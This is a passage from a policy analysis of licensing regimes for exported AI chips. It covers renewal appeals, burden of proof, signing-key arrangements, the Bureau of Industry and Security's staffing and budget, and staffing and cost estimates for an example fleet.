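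The plants could keep using their existing machines because the permission covered only deliveries. Even so, the licensing problems limited how far Samsung and SK Hynix could refit their factories and helped a Chinese competitor take market share from them, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. If an operating license had lapsed during similar negotiations, the site would have shut down.

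### What firearm appeals show about accuracy

The FBI's background checks on gun buyers produce far more refusals and appeals than a chip licensor would. In 2023 the bureau denied 116,587 purchases and received 22,615 challenges, according to its *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024). By the end of the year it had overturned 6,263 of the challenged denials (28%), upheld 55% and not yet resolved the other 17%.

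People who know they can't legally own a gun have little reason to appeal, so challenged denials are probably wrong more often than others. The 28% therefore can't be treated as the error rate for all denials. The 6,263 reversals equal about 5% of the year's denials, although some of the challenges may concern denials from earlier years. That 5% leaves out people the FBI wrongly denied who didn't appeal. If unchallenged denials were wrong as often as those in resolved challenges, about 39,000 denials, or a third of the year's total, would have been wrong.

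The federal firearms bureau, which follows up selected denials, found a lower rate. It received 9,009 referrals in 2023 and found that 231 of those people, or 2.6%, had the right to own a gun. These referrals aren't a random sample either, because the bureau only takes cases that meet certain guidelines. None of these rates covers wrong approvals.

In 27% of the successful challenges, fingerprints showed that the FBI had matched the buyer with somebody else's record. Another 22% involved incomplete state records. The FBI attributed only 525, or 8%, to an incorrect decision in its own check. If chip renewals were similar, better records would prevent more wrong refusals than better-trained reviewers.

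If a chip licensor refused 80 site renewals a year and operators appealed at the same rate as in the firearm system, it would receive about 16 appeals. But operators losing $150,000 a day would probably appeal nearly all the refusals. If all 80 were appealed and 28% of the appeals succeeded, the licensor would have wrongly refused about 22 sites. With so few cases, it could reinvestigate every refusal, including those that nobody appealed, which would measure its accuracy much better than a reversal rate.

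Appeals can also stall when an office is busy. The FBI temporarily stopped processing thousands of firearm appeals and moved about 70 appeal analysts to new background checks, according to a USA Today story summarized in *Is The Background Check System Overwhelmed?* (2016), an article in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom. A licensor should forbid such transfers, because a surge in renewals is also likely to produce more refusals.

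### The hard choices

#### Whether chips keep running during an appeal

An operator would argue that winning an appeal is worthless if its customers have already left. The licensor would reply that a guilty operator could appeal just to keep its chips running. Over 30 days, an average site provides 1.8 million chip-hours, which a prohibited customer might use to finish training a model.

What the licensor should do depends on why it refused the renewal. If some chips are missing, it can keep issuing two-week licenses to the chips that reply correctly, and the missing ones will stop when their licenses expire. If the problem is a prohibited customer, every chip may reply correctly while the violation continues. In that case, the licensor could make the short licenses conditional on the operator cutting off that customer, and end them if it finds that the customer still has access.

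#### Who has to prove what

The licensor can't search an operator's contracts or storerooms from its office, so it would want the operator to prove compliance. But an operator can't easily prove that a customer isn't secretly working for somebody else. The fairest way to divide the burden of proof is for the operator to prove matters within its control, such as where its chips are and who pays for them. The licensor should have to prove accusations, such as that the operator lied or that a customer is a front.

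The licensor would also need a standard of proof. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Using that standard for renewals would imply that stopping an honest site is as bad as leaving a diverted one running. A government that considers leaving a diverted site running four times as bad would refuse renewal once the probability of diversion exceeded 20%, a much weaker standard than most courts use.

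Commerce already has to justify delays in licensing private satellites that observe the Earth. Under that rule, as posted on CustomsMobile, an applicant who has waited 60 days can ask Commerce to grant the license. Commerce must do so within three days unless it has "specific, credible evidence" that the applicant won't comply, or the two sides agree to more time. For a chip license, the wait would have to be much shorter.

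#### Reasons that rest on classified evidence

An operator needs to know the details of an accusation to answer it. If the licensor says only that intelligence links a customer to the Chinese military, the operator can't point out that the licensor has confused the customer with a company that has a similar name. But if the licensor reveals an intercepted message, it may lose the source and warn other smugglers.

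The rule in CustomsMobile's *§ 515.15* requires the Federal Maritime Commission, which licenses shipping intermediaries, to state the facts behind a proposed denial "in detail". To protect national security, BIS can withhold its reasons. If a case reaches court, BIS can show the judge classified evidence in private, without the other side present.

A chip licensor could often avoid basing a refusal on classified evidence by using intelligence only to decide where to inspect. If a tip led inspectors to a site and they found 200 chips missing, the licensor could refuse renewal based on their count. Where this isn't possible, the licensor could give the operator an unclassified summary and let a lawyer with a security clearance challenge the full evidence for the operator.

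#### Whether foreign operators can appeal

Most operators in the first schemes would be outside the United States. Part 756 lets "any person directly and adversely affected", American or not, appeal within the Commerce Department. In court, a foreign company would be worse off than an American one, because companies abroad can rarely invoke the US Constitution.

A government has reason to fund hearings for foreign companies, because they bought their chips legally and future buyers will look at how the licensor treats them. It might still not want to spend public money on these companies, some of which it suspects of smuggling. A licensor could grant an appeal in exchange for the operator's agreement to accept inspections and hand over records. Holding hearings by video would spare operators a trip to Washington.

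Customers could also claim that a refusal directly affects them, and their contracts can be large. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Chinese company Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. If every large customer at a site could bring its own appeal, one refusal might lead to two dozen cases. Letting customers submit evidence in the operator's appeal would be more manageable.

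#### Who pays for a wrong refusal

Neither Part 750 nor Part 756 provides compensation to an exporter when BIS reverses a denial. Operators have a stronger claim to compensation than exporters, since wrongly refusing a renewal stops equipment they already own. But officials who feared large payouts might approve doubtful sites, and an operator could be compensated for a refusal that its own late paperwork caused.

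A fund that all operators pay into could compensate them at a fixed daily rate, but only for the licensor's errors. If 22 wrong refusals a year each stopped an average site for 30 days, replacing the lost revenue in full would cost about $99 million a year, or $20 for each chip in the fleet. Granting short licenses during appeals would reduce the cost, because fewer sites would stop.

### One site from a failed check to a decision

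Suppose the site in Johor has 2,500 chips whose licenses expire on 30 June. Its case might go like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | In a location check, 2,460 chips reply in 40 ms instead of the usual 10, and 40 don't reply. The software refers the case and sends the operator the list of chips and times. |
| 2 June | The operator finds that its internet provider has switched to a backup cable. The provider switches back, and the 2,460 chips pass. |
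| 5 June | The operator says it sent the other 40 chips, in five servers, for repair and forgot to report it. It supplies a receipt. |
| 9 June | The repair company tells the licensor that it doesn't have the servers. |
| 12 June | Two officials sign a notice of intent to refuse the whole site because of a false statement. The notice describes the evidence and gives the operator ten days to respond. |
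| 22 June | The operator replies that the repair company has a second depot, which the licensor didn't contact. |
| 26 June | A new reviewer learns that the second depot has four of the servers but not the fifth. The reviewer confirms the refusal, and the operator appeals. |
| 30 June | The quarterly licenses expire. The licensor issues two-week licenses to the 2,460 chips. |
| 14 July | The appeal official holds a hearing by video, and the licensor issues a second set of two-week licenses. |
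| 24 July | The appeal official renews the site's licenses but blocks the eight chips from the fifth server, and orders a count of every chip at the site. |

The operator had to account for its chips, so it lost the licenses for the eight it couldn't account for. The rest of the site kept running because the licensor had to prove that the operator had lied, and a missing server wasn't enough to prove that.

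The case took 53 days. If the licensor had used BIS's deadlines and rejected the operator's explanation, the refusal in the 12 June notice would have become final on 27 July, and the operator couldn't have appealed before then. Without the short licenses, its site would already have been off for 27 days, at a cost of about $4 million.

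## Who would do the work, how many people and at what cost

The disputed renewal in Johor would have occupied at least four officials: two who signed the notice, a new reviewer, and the official who heard the appeal. Some organization has to employ them, along with the people who run the signing servers and deal with the other 1,999 sites.

### Four possible licensors

| Licensor | What it would start with | What it would lack | Main risk |
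|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency, such as BIS | Lists of restricted companies, officers in embassies, and the power to demand exporters' records | Spare staff, and experience of running a service that can't stop | A government might use renewals as leverage in trade talks |
| New regulator | A statute written for the job | Staff, intelligence and foreign contacts | It could take years to become competent |
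| Chip manufacturer | Device IDs, public keys and servers | The power to compel records or enter buildings | It earns revenue from the customers it would have to refuse |
| International body | Inspection rights in member countries, if a treaty grants them | The treaty | Members could block decisions about their own companies |

Petrie would not let manufacturers decide whether to renew licenses, because of a possible conflict of interest. Petrie's example is a company that avoids refusals because they make bad publicity. A manufacturer would also have a commercial motive to avoid them, since a customer whose chips it had just stopped might buy the next batch from a competitor.

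Petrie therefore divides the work. Operators send their information straight to the regulator, which decides on each license and signs it, and the manufacturer delivers the signed licenses. The manufacturer could still delay a license, so operators should also be able to download their license files from the regulator, in case the manufacturer's servers fail or it is in a dispute with an operator.

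*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body administer the licenses, as part of a system that could pause large AI training runs worldwide. One country's agency would have difficulty doing that, because other governments wouldn't let it switch off their data centers. Export control can begin without a treaty, since the exporting country can set conditions on the chips it sells.

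The best argument for a new regulator is that it would be further removed from trade policy. BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a truce with China, and a government could bargain with operating licenses in the same way. A data center might then lose the use of its chips over a tariff dispute, and foreign buyers would consider that risk when choosing a supplier. But a new regulator would still need BIS's intelligence and its officers abroad. If the US started a scheme within a few years, BIS would most likely issue the licenses.

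### Who holds the signing key

Al Ramiah and colleagues identify forged licenses as a key enforcement risk. If somebody stole the regulator's private key, the licensor would have to replace the matching public key in the firmware of all 5 million chips in the example fleet and block the old version. Smugglers wouldn't install the update, so their chips would keep accepting forged licenses.

Petrie's precaution of requiring several regulators' signatures could also work with a fraction of them, such as two out of three. Suppose three offices hold one key each. Each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and each office has a 1% chance of being unable to sign on a given day. If these events are independent, the rules compare like this:

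| Signatures required | Chance in a year that thieves can forge licenses | Chance on a given day that nobody can issue licenses |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one office | 1% | 1% |
| All three offices | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of the three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring all three signatures protects best against theft, but any office could halt the fleet by failing to sign. Requiring two of the three is safer than a single key against both theft and a shutdown. The advantage shrinks if the offices use the same equipment, because one flaw could expose every key. The choice of offices is also political. If BIS, the Energy Department and an allied government each held a key and any two could sign, none of them could issue or block licenses alone.

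The licensor could also keep its master keys offline and use them only to authorize working keys. The working keys would sign the files and expire after a few weeks, so a stolen one would be useful only briefly. The chip would have to check both levels of signature, and Petrie's minimal design doesn't include that check.

Manufacturers hold the keys that sign their chips' firmware. Petrie warns that a thief with such a key could make altered firmware look genuine, and that an employee could insert a hidden weakness. Either could disable licensing without the regulator's key. The licensor would therefore have to inspect how manufacturers protect their keys and have independent engineers review each firmware release.

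### Whether BIS has the capacity

#### Staff

*Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024. The licensing unit, Export Administration, grew only from 217 to 218. Most of the new positions went to enforcement and to a new office that looks for foreign threats in communications technology. Meanwhile, the number of license applications BIS processed rose 53% between fiscal 2013 and 2023.

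Only some of Export Administration's 218 positions are for licensing officers, because the unit also writes regulations, monitors treaty compliance and investigates imports for possible tariffs. Budget figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) count positions by unit, not by job, so they don't show how many people decide license applications. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) mentions 33 technical staff, but they determine whether the goods in enforcement cases needed a license.

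BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016. The plan estimated how often staff did each task and how long it took, but GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS now plans one year at a time. It tracks how many applications it processes but not the hours they require, and it didn't give GAO the model behind its latest staffing assessment. A renewal office would need to estimate the hours per case before it opened, because it couldn't let cases wait if it was short of staff.

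BIS has since lost many people. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics in spring 2026, cites data from the government's personnel office showing that BIS's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. Bloomberg also found that nearly a fifth of the 218 licensing-unit employees had left, but this count is less certain because it relied on LinkedIn profiles, BIS's website and interviews. Those who left reportedly included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. BIS hoped to add 100 staff by July, which would nearly restore its headcount but would not replace the experience it had lost.

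In a letter that month, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many employees had left BIS and whether staffing explained its slower reviews. She wrote that about 20% of staff had left, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department. Reuters had reported a year earlier that jobs for export control officers in China were vacant, and that one US official considered the licensing backlog the longest in more than three decades (MarineLink's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025)).

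Management could be as big a problem as staff numbers. According to Transport Topics, officials suspended all license processing for months soon after the administration took office in 2025. A three-month pause in renewals would stop every chip in the example fleet. Kessler has also reportedly insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. Spending 15 minutes on each of the fleet's 32 daily site renewals would take him eight hours a day. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that tighter control hadn't caused a backlog. Even so, a statute for operating licenses should forbid blanket pauses and specify which officials can decide a renewal.

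#### Budget

| Fiscal year | Budget | Positions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | 585 | Enacted |
| 2026 | $303 million | 830 | Requested |
| 2026 | $235 million | Not given | Enacted |
| 2027 | $450 million | 1,077 | Requested |

Congress gave BIS 23% more for 2026 than it had in 2024, but much less than the administration wanted. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the enacted figure for 2026, and *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) gives the 2027 request.

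According to Kessler, most of the new money in the 2027 request is for enforcement, which would grow from $122 million and 299 positions to $301 million and 669 positions. The licensing unit would get $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement cases, and $20 million for tariff investigations. Even if Congress approved the full request, BIS would have few additional people to review renewals, though it would have more to inspect data centers.

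#### Computer systems

BIS processes applications on an unclassified system, while the other departments review them on a classified one run by the Defense Department. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a separate classified website, which few people in those departments can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they don't always know whether a report exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the dispute process, during which BIS shares more information. A renewal office that aimed to decide cases in five days couldn't work this way.

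GAO also heard that BIS had dropped license conditions without consulting the departments that wanted them. Defense officials cited seven licenses. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, but said those conditions were redundant or didn't apply. For operating licenses, the signing server could reject any decision whose conditions had changed since the last official approved it. Commerce accepted all of GAO's recommendations, which included a long-term workforce plan and easier access to information.

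BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin modernizing its systems, but Congress kept its funding that year at the 2024 level. A pending bill would direct BIS to replace its main systems with a single one, and the work would continue through fiscal 2030 if Congress funds it (CongressDocket's *H.R. 4920*). A licensor would need a new system for the chip register and the signing servers whether or not BIS modernizes its own, but its reviewers would still depend on BIS's records of foreign companies.

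### How many people the example fleet would need

The number of staff for each task follows from one formula:

staff = cases a year × hours per case ÷ 1,600

A full-time employee has about 1,600 working hours a year after vacations, holidays, sick leave and training.

| Task | Cases a year | Hours each | Total hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing referred renewals | 800 | 16 | 12,800 | 8 |
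| Inspecting sites | 500 | 80 | 40,000 | 25 |
| Hearing appeals | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 55,200 | 34.5 |

These inputs are assumptions:

- **Referrals:** Software approves 90% of the 8,000 site renewals and sends the rest to a reviewer, who spends two working days on each.
- **Inspections:** The licensor makes the 400 visits described earlier, plus 100 to follow up alarms. Two inspectors spend a week on each visit, including preparation, travel and the report.
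- **Appeals:** The licensor refuses 1% of renewals, or 80 a year, and half of those operators file a formal appeal.

BIS's current pace offers a rough check. If all 218 licensing-unit employees had worked only on the 30,500 applications of 2025, they could have spent about 11 hours on each. The true figure must be lower because they have other duties, although this calculation leaves out time spent by other departments. An allowance of 16 hours is therefore generous for a routine case but may be too little for one involving a hidden owner. BIS's overseas officers each complete about 135 end-use checks a year, or one every 12 working hours. The estimate allows more than six times as long for an inspection because a data center holds thousands of chips and a wrong count could shut it down.

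#### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Low value | Total staff | High value | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 200 | 20 | 2,000 | 110 |
| Referrals a year | 136 | 28 | 8,000 | 107 |
| Hours per inspection | 12 | 13 | 160 | 60 |
| Hours per referral | 8 | 31 | 40 | 47 |
| Appeals a year | 16 | 34 | 80 | 36 |

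The number of inspections affects staffing most. Visiting every site once a year would take 100 staff for inspections alone. The licensor can choose how many inspections to do, but a low number would suffice only if the chips' signed replies were reliable enough to replace most visits.

The number of referrals matters almost as much, but the licensor has less control over it. The low value of 136 referrals assumes that software approves as large a share of cases as E-Verify does. The high value of 8,000 assumes that staff review every renewal by hand, which would take 80 people. Tolerating no failed chips would have nearly the same effect, producing about 7,340 referrals a year. An engineer who reduced accidental failures could therefore save more work than a dozen extra reviewers could do.

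Doubling the number of appeals would add fewer than two people to the staff, so a fast, generous appeal process would cost little compared with the rest of the office.

#### The rest of the office

The licensor would need support staff in addition to the 35 people working on cases. If it spent half an hour on each of 9,000 inquiries a year, an hour on each of 5,000 register entries that don't match other records, and an hour tracing the owners of each of 8,000 newly declared customers, the work would take 17,500 hours a year, or 11 more people.

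Somebody would also have to watch the signing and attestation servers at night and on weekends. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so keeping two people on duty all the time takes 11 employees. Another 25 engineers, lawyers and managers would bring the office to about 80 people, more than a third the size of BIS's licensing unit before the recent departures.

### What it would cost

BIS's licensing unit had a budget of $74.2 million for its 218 positions in 2024, or about $340,000 each. At that rate, 80 people would cost about $27 million a year. If travel for 500 inspections added $5 million, and servers, software and outside testing added $8 million, the total would be about $40 million a year, or $8 a chip, not counting the cost of building the system. A chip that rents for $2.50 an hour can earn about $21,900 a year, so the licensor would cost less than 0.04% of that.

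The 22 wrong refusals a year estimated earlier could cost operators about $99 million, more than the office itself. One additional reviewer would cost about as much as just over two days of downtime at one average site. Employing too few reviewers to save the agency money would therefore cost the economy more than it saved.

#### The estimate for the Chip Security Act

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 2026) gives a much lower figure, but for a different job. It estimates that the Act would require ten more BIS employees, with compensation averaging $240,000 each. The cost would be $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or between $1 million and $3 million a year.

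Those ten people would finish the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. Exporters would put the security mechanisms in place. BIS wouldn't have to decide every quarter whether each site's chips could keep running, or staff a signing service overnight. Even at $240,000 each, the 35 case workers for the example fleet would alone cost about $8.3 million a year.

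The estimate includes little information about what the Act would cost companies. The Congressional Budget Office expects one new duty, giving Commerce information on request, to cost firms less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a private mandate as expensive. Requirements attached to export licenses don't count as mandates under that law, so this figure leaves out the cost of tracking chips.

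### Who would pay

#### Fees and fines

An annual fee of $8 a chip would cover the office's full cost, but it would charge small sites too little. A site with 50 chips would pay $400 a year, although one inspection there might cost the licensor $27,000 in staff time and travel. A flat fee of $20,000 a site would charge small sites too much, since the same site would pay $400 a chip while a site with 50,000 chips would pay 40 cents a chip. A modest charge for each site plus a charge for each chip would be a reasonable compromise.

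Operators should pay whether or not their licenses are renewed, so that the licensor doesn't lose money by refusing. If Congress let the licensor spend its fees without an annual vote, renewals could also continue during a government shutdown. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 prohibits fees for license applications, so a scheme under that Act would need an exception. BIS's budget lets it keep payments for some materials and services, but that isn't permission to charge for a license.

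Fines are a worse source of money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that fines would cover the cost of new enforcement agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That may be true of enforcement as a whole, but BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and a licensor couldn't plan salaries around amounts that vary so much. Relying on fines would also give it a financial reason to find violations.

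#### Operators' own costs

Operators might spend more staff time on renewals than the licensor does. If an operator needed 40 hours to collect records, answer questions and load files for each site renewal, 8,000 renewals would take 320,000 hours, or the work of 200 people. At $150,000 per person, that would cost $30 million a year. Petrie expects operators to automate most of the reporting and points out that large companies own most AI chips.

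Compliance would take a larger share of a small operator's revenue. An average operator in the example fleet has 12,500 chips and could earn about $274 million a year by renting them all out, so one compliance employee would cost it about 0.05% of revenue. The same employee would cost an operator with 100 chips nearly 7%. The licensor could let small operators with clean records file a shorter report, but it would have to watch for large companies that split their chips among small subsidiaries to qualify.

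### Starting with a small group of chips

A licensor could begin with a few exported chips and review everything by hand, then automate and expand as it learned how often honest sites failed.

| Phase | Sites | Chips | Renewals reviewed by hand each year | Inspections a year | Case staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50,000 | All 80 | 80 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | 500,000 | 200 of 800 | 200 | 12 |
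| 3 | 2,000 | 5 million | 800 of 8,000 | 500 | 35 |

The staff numbers are based on the same hours per case as before. But the signing service doesn't need fewer people when the fleet is smaller. Keeping two people on duty at all times would still take 11 employees, twice as many as the first phase needs for its cases. The licensor could avoid most of that expense at first by giving each chip a spare license that lasts a week, so that repairing a server that failed on a Saturday could wait until Monday.

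Petrie suggests attracting the first participants by letting manufacturers sell licensed chips to customers that export controls would otherwise exclude. Both the seller and the buyer would then want the scheme to work. But governments trust these customers least, and a firmware-only design is open to physical attack. A more cautious government could start with new shipments to approved data centers in countries where it already sees a high risk of diversion, and offer faster export approval in return.

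For the first two quarters, the firmware could record an expired license without stopping the chip. The licensor would then see how many sites it would have shut down by mistake, without disrupting operators. The trial would not show whether licensing deters smugglers, since a stolen chip would keep working too.

A small first phase also can't prove that wrong renewals are rare. If auditors investigated all 80 renewals in a year and found nothing wrong, the true rate of wrong renewals could still be almost 4%, and repeated visits to the same 20 sites would reveal less than visits to 80 different ones. The first phase could show whether the licensor decides on time, so Congress could forbid expansion until the licensor had gone two quarters in a row without letting a site's license expire before deciding on its renewal.
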